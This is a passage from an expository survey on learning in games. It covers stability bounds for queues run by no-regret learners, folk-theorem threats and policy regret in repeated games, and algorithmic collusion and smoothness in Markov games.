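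One queue with one server is stable if λ < μ. If the two rates are equal (and below 1), the backlog follows a random walk and grows like √t. For larger systems, number the queues and the servers from the highest rate to the lowest. Leaving aside some cases with rates of exactly 1, a coordinator who knows all the rates can keep the system stable if and only if

μ₁ + … + μₖ > λ₁ + … + λₖ for every k up to the number of queues.

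The condition is necessary because the k busiest queues send at most k packets per round, so they can't clear more than the k best servers would. When it holds, the coordinator can randomly match queues to servers each round so that every queue clears packets faster than it receives them.

The price of anarchy here is the factor by which capacity must exceed this minimum to guarantee that selfish queues are stable. A factor of 2 means that selfish queues are stable whenever a coordinator could handle twice the arrivals. Roughgarden's result for routing has a similar form, comparing total travel time at equilibrium with the optimal total for twice as many drivers.

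### Why twice the capacity is enough

A queue's regret over a window of w rounds is the number of packets it would have cleared at the best single server, minus the number it actually cleared. Gaitonde and Tardos prove that a factor of 2 is enough if, with high probability, every queue has low regret on long windows. A queue's choices may depend on the age of its oldest packet, but not on how many packets are waiting.

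To see where the 2 comes from, pick any age and call a packet old if it exceeded that age at the start of the window. Suppose that k queues still have old packets at the end of the window and that there are at least k servers. Let Sⱼ be the number of rounds in which server j could serve a packet, and Aⱼ the number of those rounds in which it received an old packet. Let N be the total number of old packets the queues cleared.

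In each of the Aⱼ rounds, server j served an old packet, because the oldest goes first. So

N ≥ A₁ + … + Aₖ.

In the other Sⱼ − Aⱼ rounds, any of the k queues could have sent server j an old packet, which would have had priority there. A queue without regret must therefore have cleared at least Sⱼ − Aⱼ packets, and all of them were old, since it still had old ones left at the end. Pairing the k queues with the k best servers gives

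N ≥ (S₁ − A₁) + … + (Sₖ − Aₖ) − total regret.

Adding the two inequalities shows that N is at least half of S₁ + … + Sₖ, apart from the regret. The queues therefore clear old packets at no less than half the combined rate of the k best servers.

This step closely resembles smoothness. If old packets cleared count as welfare, the deviations together earn at least S₁ + … + Sₖ − N, which is the (1, 1) inequality for valid utility games, and that also gives a factor of 2. But a bound for one window doesn't show that the backlog stays bounded over many windows. For this, Gaitonde and Tardos use a potential based on the age Tᵢ of the oldest packet in each queue,

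Φ = ½ Σᵢ λᵢTᵢ(Tᵢ − 1).

Φ is the sum, over every age limit τ, of the terms λᵢ(Tᵢ − τ) for the queues whose oldest packet exceeds that limit. Unlike the potential of a potential game, it does not measure what players gain by deviating. When queue i clears a packet, its next one is 1/λᵢ rounds younger on average, so each old packet cleared lowers the sum for that age limit by about 1. When k queues exceed the limit, w rounds of waiting raise that sum by at most about w(λ₁ + … + λₖ). If, for every k, the k best servers have more than twice the capacity that the k busiest queues need, then once the backlog is large, clearing lowers the sum for every age limit more than waiting raises it. A theorem by Robin Pemantle and Jeffrey Rosenthal then implies that the expected backlog stays bounded.

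The factor of 2 is the best possible. Suppose 100 queues each receive 0.0101 packets per round. One server always succeeds, and each of the other 99 succeeds with probability 0.0099. If all queues always use the fast server, each clears 0.01 packets per round, slightly more than it would clear at a slow server. No queue has regret, but 1.01 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves. A coordinator could handle 1.96 times these arrivals, and this ratio approaches 2 as the number of queues grows.

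Fu, Hu and Lin (2022), in *Stability of Decentralized Queueing Networks Beyond Complete Bipartite Cases*, show that doubling the capacity is also enough when each queue can reach only some of the servers. They suggest that the gap between learners and a coordinator tends to be smaller in such networks.

### Why the oldest packet has to go first

If servers instead pick at random among the packets they receive, no constant factor is enough. Gaitonde and Tardos prove this with a family of examples. One example has a million queues and a million servers. One busy queue receives 0.02 packets per round, and the others receive 0.0001 each. One fast server succeeds half the time, and the rest succeed 0.99% of the time.

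About 100 packets arrive at the light queues in each round. Suppose 49 light queues join the busy queue at the fast server, and every other light queue with a packet uses a slow server of its own. A packet at the fast server gets through with probability 0.5/50 = 1%, so none of the 50 queues there would gain by moving to a slow server. A 51st packet would get through with probability 0.98%, so no other queue would gain by joining. The queues play a Nash equilibrium in every round, and average regret vanishes. But the busy queue clears only half of the packets it receives, although a coordinator could handle almost 25 times the arrivals.

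With n queues, the required factor grows at least like the cube root of n. Serving the oldest packet first prevents this growth because the busy queue's packets become old enough that they are served first at the fast server. The light queues then do better at other servers.

### When the better choice looks like a mistake

In a second paper, *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (2020), Gaitonde and Tardos argue that low regret can be short-sighted. In their example, two queues each receive 0.51 packets per round. The first server always succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 0.49. If both queues always use the first server, each clears about 0.5 packets per round, more than the 0.49 it would clear with the second, so neither has regret. But 1.02 packets arrive per round and only 1 leaves, so after 10,000 rounds about 200 packets are waiting.

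Suppose Ann's queue instead uses the slow server in a random 5% of rounds, while Ben's queue keeps using the fast one. The fast server still clears a packet every round, because Ben always sends one. The slow server adds 0.05 × 0.49 = 0.0245, so together the queues can clear 1.0245 packets per round, more than the 1.02 that arrive, and both are now stable. A share slightly above 4.1% would have been enough.

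Ann benefits too. Servers handle the oldest packet first, which keeps the two backlogs about equally old, so each queue clears about 0.512 packets per round while the backlogs last. Ann goes to the fast server less often than before, but her packets are older when she does, and she wins there 51.3% of the time.

This success rate is also why she has regret. In the rounds when she used the slow server, her packet had a 49% chance of being cleared, while at the fast server it would have had a 51.3% chance. Given these ages, always using the fast server would have cleared about 0.513 packets per round instead of 0.512. But if she did that, both queues would go back to clearing 0.5. In simulations by Gaitonde and Tardos, learners using EXP3, a version of exponential weights for players who see only the payoff of the action they took, behaved in the same short-sighted way.

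### Patient queues need less capacity

To model more far-sighted players, Gaitonde and Tardos let each queue commit to fixed probabilities pᵢⱼ of using each server j. A queue's cost is the long-run rate at which the age of its oldest packet grows. With one queue and one server, this age rises by one each round, and each success removes the oldest packet, leaving one that is on average 1/λ rounds younger. If λ > μ, the age therefore grows at a long-run rate of 1 − μ/λ.

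With several queues, the rate depends on the worst bottleneck. For a group G of queues with priority over all the others, let

f(G) = Σⱼ μⱼ·[1 − Πᵢ(1 − pᵢⱼ)] / Σᵢ λᵢ,

where i runs over the group. The bracket is the probability that at least one member uses server j, so f(G) is the number of packets the group can clear for each one it receives. The group with the lowest ratio ages fastest, at a rate of 1 − f(G) if the ratio is below 1. The same calculation then gives the rates of the remaining queues, with whatever capacity the first group leaves them.

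When both queues in the example always use the fast server, f = 1/1.02 and they age by about 0.02 rounds per round. A patient queue can reduce its own aging rate to zero by occasionally using the slow server, so this no-regret outcome is not an equilibrium of the patient game.

Gaitonde and Tardos prove that the patient game always has an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium is stable if capacity exceeds the coordinator's minimum by a factor of e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58, the best possible constant. Suppose 100 queues each pick uniformly at random among 100 servers that always succeed. A given server receives at least one packet with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634, so the system is unstable if each queue receives 0.64 packets per round, although a coordinator could handle almost 1. No queue can do better by changing its own probabilities, because the others use all servers equally.

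The proof starts from an equilibrium at which some backlog grows, and considers the k queues in the worst bottleneck. Their probabilities over all servers sum to k. Gaitonde and Tardos compare the equilibrium with an arrangement in which each of the k best servers receives a total probability of 1 from these queues, and the other servers receive none. They gradually shift probability from servers above this target to servers below it, and show that no shift lets the k queues clear more packets.

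At equilibrium, no queue can help the group by shifting, because any such shift would also lower that queue's own ageing rate, and the queue would already have made it. After some shifts the queues are no longer at equilibrium, but further shifts help even less than they would have at the start, because the servers the queues are leaving have become less crowded and those they are joining more crowded.

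At the end, each of the k best servers receives a packet with probability at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is more than 1 − 1/e. The group therefore clears at least (1 − 1/e)(μ₁ + … + μₖ) packets per round at equilibrium. If capacity exceeds the minimum by a factor of e/(e − 1), the group clears more packets than it receives, so its backlog cannot be growing.

A bottleneck may contain smaller groups with the same ratio. A queue might then reject a shift that helps the whole group because the shift would hurt a smaller group it also belongs to. To avoid this problem, the full proof sorts the queues into levels and shifts their probabilities level by level.

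A smoothness proof would instead have each player switch directly to one alternative action. Gaitonde and Tardos note that deviations to a single other server give only a factor of 2. Ageing rates are also not linear in a queue's own probabilities, so a queue's ageing rate when it mixes two servers is not the average of its rates from using each alone. A smoothness inequality for packets cleared per round could not have given 1.58, because it would also cover queues with no regret, which may need a factor close to 2.

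The lower factor applies to queues at equilibrium. Gaitonde and Tardos leave open whether any natural way of learning leads queues to an equilibrium, or at least keeps the system stable with less than twice the capacity.

### When patience fails and cooperation works

*Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems* (Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet, 2021) shows that minimizing policy regret does not guarantee stability below a factor of 2 either, even though policy regret seems a natural way to make learners patient because it counts how a different choice would have changed later rounds.

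In one example, 20 queues each receive 0.05 packets per round on average, and 20 servers each succeed with probability 0.0975. In the first part of every window, the queues share servers in pairs, so they clear at most 0.975 packets per round on average while 1 arrives. In the second part, each queue has a server to itself, and the backlog shrinks. The queues rotate through the servers in step throughout both parts.

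A queue that switched to fixed probabilities would do slightly better in the first part but keep colliding with others in the second. If the two parts have suitable lengths, a queue doesn't benefit from switching, yet the backlog grows from window to window. This happens with capacity at 1.95 times the minimum, so the bound of 1.58 for patient equilibria depends on all queues using fixed probabilities instead of a timed schedule.

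Queues that cooperate need almost no extra capacity. ADEQUA, an algorithm by Sentenac and colleagues, keeps the queues stable whenever a coordinator could. The queues share a random seed, so they all explore in the same rounds. In some of these rounds, they try different servers to estimate the service rates. In others, pairs of queues send packets to the same server to estimate each other's arrival rates. The rest of the time, each queue computes the coordinator's schedule from its own estimates, and the shared seed makes them all draw the same matching.

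The coordinator's schedule is also a correlated equilibrium of the patient game, so patient queues that have reached it have no reason to abandon it. But ADEQUA requires each queue to know the number of queues and to have a unique index and the shared seed. *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems* (Freund, Lykouris and Weng, 2022) gives a simpler algorithm that performs efficiently without communication, shared randomness or individual identities. All queues must still run the same algorithm, whereas the factor-of-2 guarantee holds for any mixture of low-regret methods.

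### Servers that can hold one packet

Real servers usually have a small buffer. Abel and colleagues let each server hold one packet and keep trying to serve it. A server rejects all arriving packets if its buffer is full; otherwise it accepts one of them at random. A queue's payoff is 1 if a server accepts its packet, even if the server has not yet served it.

Without buffers, a queue that receives 0.5 packets per round can't be stable if each server succeeds only a third of the time, however many servers there are, because the queue can use only one server per round. With buffers, two such servers are enough. If the queue alternates between them, each server has two chances to clear its packet before the queue sends it another, so the server is free with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which is higher than the arrival rate of 0.5.

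Abel and colleagues prove that learners are stable if every queue receives fewer than 0.5 packets per round and total service capacity is more than three times total arrivals. If all servers are occupied at least half the time, they clear packets at half their total capacity or more. If some server is free more than half the time, any queue with a long backlog could have sent packets there. Because the queue has no regret, it clears at least 0.5 packets per round, which is more than it receives. This bound doesn't require oldest-first service. They also show that a factor of at least 2 is necessary, but their simulations needed much less capacity than either factor implies. With three queues and three servers, backlogs grew steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity.

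Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, found the exact factor. If no queue receives more than λₘₐₓ packets per round, learners need

1/(1 − λₘₐₓ)

times as much total capacity as arrivals. For λₘₐₓ = 0.5 this is 2, which closes the gap that Abel and colleagues left. For λₘₐₓ = 0.1 it is only 1.11.

The proof replaces the two cases with a single trade-off. Let λ and μ now be the total arrival and service rates, N the number of packets in all the queues, and L the length of the longest queue. Suppose the least busy server is occupied for a fraction b of a long window of W rounds. Every server is then occupied at least that often, so, up to small errors, N changes by at most

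(λ − bμ)W.

The least busy server was free the rest of the time. A long queue without regret must therefore have cleared at least (1 − b)W packets, so L changes by at most

(λₘₐₓ − (1 − b))W.

Multiplying the second line by μ and adding it to the first cancels b, so the potential N + μL changes by at most (λ − (1 − λₘₐₓ)μ)W. This bound is negative exactly when capacity exceeds arrivals by the stated factor. The rest of the proof is the same as without buffers.

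With buffers and many small queues, the required factor approaches 1, whereas without buffers it can be close to 2 however small the queues are. In the earlier example with 100 queues, a packet sent to an idle slow server had a success probability of only 0.0099, so the queues did not use it. With a buffer, an idle server accepts any packet sent to it, and a queue that never uses it has large regret.

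### What a single learner loses

Inefficiency can arise even without competition between queues. Suppose one queue receives 0.5 packets per round and has nine servers with buffers, each with a service rate of 0.1. If it picks a server at random in every round, it finds the buffer free exactly half the time. It then clears 0.5 packets per round, the same rate at which they arrive, so its backlog is unbounded. The servers' total capacity is 0.9, which is 1.8 times the arrival rate. With more and slower servers, this ratio approaches 2.

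The random choice nevertheless has no regret, because every server is free equally often. Palma Foster and Tardos show that no learner without regret can do worse. In general, let ρⱼ = μⱼ/(1 − μⱼ) be the odds that server j succeeds in a given round, and let ρ be the sum of these odds. On average, a packet that server j accepts blocks it for 1/ρⱼ later rounds. If the queue sends R packets successfully over T rounds, Rⱼ of them to server j, then server j was free for at least about T − Rⱼ/ρⱼ rounds. With no regret, R must be at least this large, so

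Rⱼ ≥ ρⱼ(T − R).

Summing this over the servers gives R ≥ ρ(T − R), so the queue clears at least ρ/(1 + ρ) packets per round while it has a backlog. For the nine servers, ρ = 9 × (0.1/0.9) = 1, so the guarantee is 0.5 packets per round.

Taking the servers in turn would be better, because each one would have nine rounds to clear its packet. The queue would clear 1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61 packets per round. Palma Foster and Tardos prove that a no-regret learner achieves at least 77% of what the best policy could achieve without seeing the buffers, so it loses less than a factor of 1.3.

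The factor of 2 at λₘₐₓ = 0.5 is therefore only partly due to learning. With many slow servers, a queue that uses them in turn needs a total capacity of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to clear 0.5 packets per round, which is 1.39 times the arrival rate. A queue that picks servers at random needs a capacity of 1.

Standard learners can come very close to the guarantee. Palma Foster and Tardos simulated EXP3 for 100 million rounds with three servers with rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. It cleared 0.6062 packets per round, compared with a guarantee of 0.60625 and an upper limit of 0.685 for any policy that can't observe the buffers.

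### The alternative that regret imagines

In all these results for no-regret queues, regret is a one-step counterfactual. It counts the rounds in which a different server would have taken the packet, but leaves out the effect of the switch on later rounds.

In the nine-server example, each server is free half the time, so the regret calculation assumes that always using server 1 would clear 0.5 packets per round. A queue that did this would clear only 0.1, because its own earlier packets would keep blocking the server. This overestimate helps, because a learner has to spread its packets widely to match it. In the example with arrivals of 0.51, the same kind of error does harm, because it makes the fast server look better than it would be if Ann always used it. That discourages the occasional use of the slow server that would stabilise both queues.

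Comparing with a single server also excludes plans that depend on timing, such as taking servers in turn. Comparing with a richer set of plans is possible in principle, but in general Markov games this can make no regret computationally hard to achieve. Baudin, Scarsini and Venel (2023), in *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems*, remark that there is no widely accepted way to extend no-regret learning to systems whose state depends on the players' actions.

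Baudin and colleagues study a different kind of carryover, in which players choose when to join a single queue. Each player receives one new job per period and prefers to join late, but any job that misses the deadline incurs a penalty and returns in the next period. At equilibrium, some jobs can be late even when there is time to serve them all and every player could have avoided the risk by joining earlier. They show that the backlog still stays bounded if the penalty is high enough, both for players who reach an equilibrium in each period and for learners using a version of exponential weights. For the learners, the required penalty depends on the number of jobs in the system.

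## Repeated games with memory: threats and worse equilibria

In queues and budgeted auctions, rounds affect one another because packets or money carry over. Players can also link rounds by remembering what others did and responding to it. A price of anarchy bound for the stage game then puts almost no limit on how bad the repeated game's equilibria can be.

### A perfect stage game with terrible equilibria

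Suppose two players each choose G or H, with these payoffs:

| | Other player chooses G | Other player chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from G | 3 | 0 |
| Payoff from H | 2 | −1 |

G always gives a payoff 1 higher than H, so it is strictly dominant. The only coarse correlated equilibrium is (G, G), which is also the optimum, so the stage game's price of anarchy is 1.

Now suppose the players repeat the game forever in a ten-round cycle, with seven rounds of (H, H) and then three of (G, G). Each player averages (3·3 − 7)/10 = 0.2 per round. Playing (G, G) every round would give each player 3, so the ratio is 15.

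A threat can keep them in this cycle. If either player departs from it, the other will play H forever. Someone who switches to G in an H round gets 0 instead of −1, but can never again get more than 0. It is therefore better to follow the cycle as long as its remaining payoffs are worth more than 0 at the worst moment, which is the first of the seven H rounds. If a payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as one now, this requires

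4δ⁷ − 3δ¹⁰ > 1,

which holds for every δ between about 0.952 and 1.

Other cycles are worse. If the players choose (G, G) in a fraction p of rounds and (H, H) in the rest, each averages 4p − 1. With p = 0.251, the average is 0.004 and the ratio is 750. The ratio grows without limit as p approaches 1/4. As in earlier examples, it depends on where zero lies on the payoff scale. Adding 1 to every payoff caps the ratio at 4, but the price of anarchy of the stage game is still 1.

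The threat of playing H forever is not very convincing, because the punisher would do better by playing G. Game theorists therefore often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium after every history, including those in which somebody has deviated. The bad cycle meets this requirement if both players instead respond to any deviation by restarting the cycle from the first of its seven H rounds. A player who deviates in an H round gets 0 instead of −1, but then has to go through all seven H rounds. The player does not gain from this if the cycle is worth more than 0 at its start, which is the same condition on δ as before.

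### The folk theorem

A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player best-responds. It is 0 in the game above. No equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax value.

The folk theorem, as given in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986), concerns payoffs that the players could reach by mixing outcomes of the stage game and that give each player more than their minimax value. For any such payoffs, if the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs. The players follow a plan that produces the payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold that player to their minimax value forever.

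The price of anarchy of the repeated game depends on the stage game's minimax values rather than its equilibria. If the sum of the minimax values is positive, the price of anarchy is at most the optimal welfare divided by that sum. It can come close to this bound if there are feasible payoffs just above the minimax values.

For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove the same result for subgame perfect equilibria. After a deviation, both players minimax each other for a limited number of rounds, and they restart the punishment if either deviates from it. With three or more players, the set of feasible payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. This condition makes it possible to reward the punishers without also rewarding the player they punished.

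In their counterexample, three players each choose one of two actions, and all get 1 if the three choices match and 0 if they don't. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, but then they also get 0. No subgame perfect equilibrium gives any player less than 1/4, the expected payoff when all three choose uniformly at random. The price of anarchy is therefore at most 4 for subgame perfect equilibria but unbounded for Nash equilibria.

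Whether threats work also depends on the horizon. If both players in the G/H game know which round is last, no threat can affect that round, so they play (G, G). The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long two-player game, a small probability that the players are irrational in a particular way can bring back nearly all the outcomes of the infinite game.

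Threats can also make equilibria easier to find. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) shows how to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game in polynomial time, under assumptions that let punishers coordinate in secret through encryption. But the punishers may have no incentive to carry out their threats.

### Threats in games with states

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, the general model of carryover between rounds. *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014) lists the conditions: the long-run feasible payoffs and minimax values must not depend on the starting state, and the set of feasible payoffs must have full dimension.

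The first two conditions hold in irreducible games, where no single player can prevent the game from eventually moving from any state to any other. The current state then has little effect on the distant future, so patient players can threaten one another much as they would in a repeated game. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) proves a folk theorem for players who see only the state and a noisy public signal of one another's actions. The signals must be informative enough to distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

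Irreversible changes can remove the threats. Suppose that once anybody has played G, both players get 3 in every later round whatever they do. A player who leaves the bad cycle then gets 0 once and 3 forever after, so no patient player would stay in it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that a one-shot game can be seen as a stochastic game that moves to a permanent state after the first round, and in that game threats cannot affect what players do.

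### Why threats weaken in large groups

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) note in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that, under the folk theorem, repetition can support cooperation that is impossible in a single round but also raises the price of anarchy. They prove that neither effect is large when players see only noisy signals and no individual has much influence on those signals.

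Formally, the condition is that when one player changes their action, the probability of any set of signals rises to at most e^ε times its previous value plus a small constant γ. Computer scientists call this differential privacy and normally use it to protect personal data. Here it limits how much a deviation can raise the probability of punishment. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all future rounds together are worth at most δ/(1 − δ), and one deviation can change their expected value by at most about (ε + γ) times that amount. A player will therefore not give up more than this in the current round to avoid punishment.

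With δ = 0.99 and ε + γ = 0.0001, the limit is about 0.01. In every equilibrium of the repeated game, the players then play an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in each round, which is a Nash equilibrium if the signals are public and a correlated equilibrium if they are private. Bounds for the stage game therefore apply with a small error, for example to thousands of drivers who see only rough traffic counts. But the players must not be too patient, because at δ = 0.9999 the limit is about 1 and no longer rules anything out.

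### No regret excludes good threats as well as bad ones

In small groups, the no-regret assumption excludes the bad cycle. A player who had always chosen G against the other's actual moves would have earned 3 in each of three rounds and 0 in the other seven, for an average of 0.9. The player actually averaged 0.2, so the average external regret is 0.7, however long the game lasts. Since G always earns 1 more than H, a player's average regret is the share of rounds in which they chose H. No-regret players therefore choose G almost all the time, and their price of anarchy is 1.

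The assumption also excludes cooperation that depends on threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is strictly dominant, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar et al., 2026), each player gets 0.2 if both defect. If both play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, each averages 0.6. This is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, but both players' external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it is calculated as if a player could have defected every time while the other kept cooperating.

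A player who knows the other is using tit-for-tat has no reason to reduce this regret. The same is true in the bad cycle, where always playing G would actually have earned about 0 per round rather than 0.9. Low external regret is a reasonable assumption when the other players hardly react to what one player does, but much less reasonable for two firms that watch each other's prices.

### Policy regret

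To take the others' reactions into account, policy regret treats a player's payoff in round t as a function uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) of all their own actions so far. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* defines the policy regret for a fixed action a as

P(T, a) = Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋ₘ, a, …, a) − Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The first sum replaces the player's last m actions with a, where m reflects how far back the others remember.

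The two kinds of regret can conflict. An example from the paper's proof can be read as a seller whose customers remember the last two rounds. If the seller was honest in both, honesty earns 1/2 in the current round and cheating earns 1. Otherwise the seller earns nothing. The best policy is to always be honest, which earns 1/2 per round and has no policy regret. But its external regret is 1/2 per round, because cheating every time would have earned 1 per round if the customers had still remembered only honesty. A seller without external regret must cheat almost every time the customers trust them. Since trust requires two honest rounds, this can happen at most once in three rounds, so the seller averages at most 1/3 and has a policy regret of at least 1/6 per round.

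The conflict disappears if both players use stable no-regret algorithms, meaning ones whose strategies change little when the last few rounds change. Exponential weights and EXP3 are both stable in this sense. The paper proves that a player's expected policy regret is then at most their external regret plus a term that measures how strongly the opponent reacts, and both grow more slowly than T. Liu and colleagues object that this restricts opponents too much, since it assumes they barely respond to recent play. That assumption rules out tit-for-tat and the threats behind the folk theorem.

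Without stability, low policy regret does not guarantee good welfare. In the bad cycle, always playing G would earn about 0 and always playing H would earn −1, so players who average 0.2 have no policy regret.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows that play without policy regret converges to a set of policy equilibria, which includes every coarse correlated equilibrium as well as others. Roughgarden showed that the worst coarse correlated equilibrium of a smooth game is no worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. The paper leaves open whether this result extends to policy equilibria. The G/H game implies that it does not, even if players remember only one round. Suppose each player chooses H if the other has just played G. If the other has just played H, a shared random draw makes both choose G with probability 1/3 and H otherwise. The players are then at (G, G) in a quarter of rounds and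 at (H, H) in the rest, so each averages 0. A player who always chose G would always face H and get 0. One who always chose H would face G a third of the time and get 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. Neither player gains by switching to a fixed action, so this is a policy equilibrium with zero welfare, even though the game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is optimal.

### Learning against opponents who react

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend policy regret to two-player Markov games. In episode t, the opponent uses a policy fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ) that depends on the learner's policies so far. The learner's policy regret is

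PR(T) = max over π of Σₜ [ V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πᵗ, fₜ(π¹, …, πᵗ)) ],

where V is the learner's expected total reward in an episode.

If the opponent can remember everything, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. The opponent might treat the learner well or badly forever depending on what the learner does in the first episode, and the learner cannot know which choice is right. Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough if the rule f may change arbitrarily between episodes, because the number of episodes needed can then grow exponentially with the size of the game, even if the opponent ignores the learner.

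Learning can be hard even when the opponent has a short memory and follows a fixed rule, because the learner may learn nothing about the opponent's response to one policy by seeing its response to another. The learner may then have to try almost every policy. With ten states, five steps and two actions, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic Markov policies, or about 10¹⁵.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this problem by assuming that opponents are consistent. That is, if two of the learner's policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent responds to both the same way there. In the example, the learner then has to estimate only 5 · 10 · 2 = 100 responses, and policy regret grows like √T. If the opponent remembers several episodes, the learner must change policy rarely and repeat each new one until the response has settled. The bound is then weaker when some states are hard to reach. *Minimax-Optimal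 Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the same kind of benchmark, comparing the learner with the best fixed policy under the response that this policy would eventually produce.

Consistency is a restrictive assumption because it rules out many threats. For example, a consistent opponent cannot punish the learner in one state for what it did in another. The results also concern only the learner's own payoff. If the opponent always best-responds to the learner's current policy, low policy regret means that the learner does nearly as well as a leader who commits to a policy first. This may be good or bad for the opponent.

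Liu and colleagues measure regret in repeated games against a stronger benchmark, in which the alternative strategies can react to past play. Two players who use tit-for-tat have low regret by this measure. A player can keep this regret low only if the alternatives do not change too much over time and neither they nor the opponents depend too strongly on the distant past. If all players minimise it, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria. In experiments, this led to more cooperation in games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperating is best for both players but risky for one who does it alone. But low regret does not guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect, whatever the other does, also have no regret by this measure.

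### Which equilibrium learners with memory reach

Since memory allows both better and worse equilibria, the outcome depends on how players move between them. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, analyse one learning process in detail. Each player has a belief about how the others respond to recent history and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. After a long period of play, players sometimes test their beliefs against what they observed. If a belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player still draws a new one with probability

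ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a small number, V is the player's expected discounted payoff, and f is a positive, increasing function. Satisfied players therefore explore less.

In the G/H game, let f be the average payoff per round plus 2, and let ξ = 0.1. A player whose belief passes the test explores about once in 160 tests in the bad cycle, but only once in 100,000 if both players always play G. Players therefore leave the bad equilibrium much sooner than the good one. Wang and Wu prove that as ξ goes to zero, the players spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest f(V) of any player. If f is the same for everyone, these equilibria are best for the worst-off player. In the G/H game, this means that both players always, or almost always, play G.

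They also prove that giving players a longer memory never lowers this minimum, because players can ignore the older rounds and do anything they could do with a shorter memory.

Players can benefit from an outcome that harms everyone else. Suppose two firms each choose a whole number of units to sell, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production is free. In one equilibrium of the stage game, each firm sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns a profit of 16. If each sold only 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. A firm that sold 4 while the other sold 3 would earn 20.

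The firms can sustain the high price by responding to any such departure by each selling 4 units for two rounds. The deviator gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so deviating is unprofitable if δ + δ² > 1, which holds for δ above about 0.62. Firms without external regret could not sustain the high price, because each would have a regret of 2 per round for not selling 4 units.

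If welfare counts only the firms' profits, collusion lowers the price of anarchy from 36/32 ≈ 1.13 to 1. If it also counts customers' gains, meaning the most they would have paid minus the price, the optimum is 72. Welfare is then 64 at the stage equilibrium and 54 under collusion, so collusion raises the price of anarchy from 72/64 ≈ 1.13 to 72/54 ≈ 1.33.

Wang and Wu show that their learning process leads to collusion in such games. If the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe one another accurately enough, then with suitable learning parameters every long-run outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest profit in the stage equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. The firms collude because those with low profits keep exploring, even though none is programmed to maximise joint profit.

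This does not show that pricing software will collude in practice, although Wang and Wu cite simulations in which Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, does. In their own process, firms must know how profits depend on everyone's output, update on a common schedule, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each of two firms can sell between 0 and 12 units, one round has 169 possible outcomes and five rounds have about 138 billion possible histories. The theorem also describes the limit of very rare exploration, so the firms may take an extremely long time to leave a competitive equilibrium.

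## Teams acting in a shared state: smoothness of long-run values

In a Markov game, a change of policy affects both the current rewards and the states that all players face later, so a smoothness inequality has to compare long-run values instead of single-round payoffs. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, wrote such an inequality for two agents who share a reward. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, wrote one for any number of players and applied it to potential games with states. In both cases, the proof from routing games needs few changes, but showing that the inequality holds is much harder.

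Suppose two agents operate a machine that earns 1 per round while running and nothing while stopped. Each agent can press a start button. A stopped machine starts with probability 0.1 if nobody presses, 0.3 if one agent does and 0.9 if both do. A running machine stops with probability 0.1 per round, whatever the agents do. If the probability of starting is q, the machine runs for a fraction q/(q + 0.1) of the time in the long run. This fraction is 50% if nobody ever presses, 75% if one agent always does and 90% if both do.

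### One agent learns while the other drifts

Radanovic and colleagues study a learner acting alongside a partner. They control only the learner and assume nothing about what the partner is trying to do. The partner might be a driver who is still getting used to a new autopilot. Play lasts for T episodes of M rounds each. Before each episode, each agent commits to a Markov policy without knowing the other's choice, and afterwards each sees the other's policy. The learner also knows the rewards and the transition probabilities.

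Let η(π₁, π₂) be the long-run average reward per round when the learner uses π₁ and the partner uses π₂. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if there is an optimal pair (π₁*, π₂*) such that, for every π₁ and π₂,

η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λ·η(π₁*, π₂*) − μ·η(π₁, π₂).

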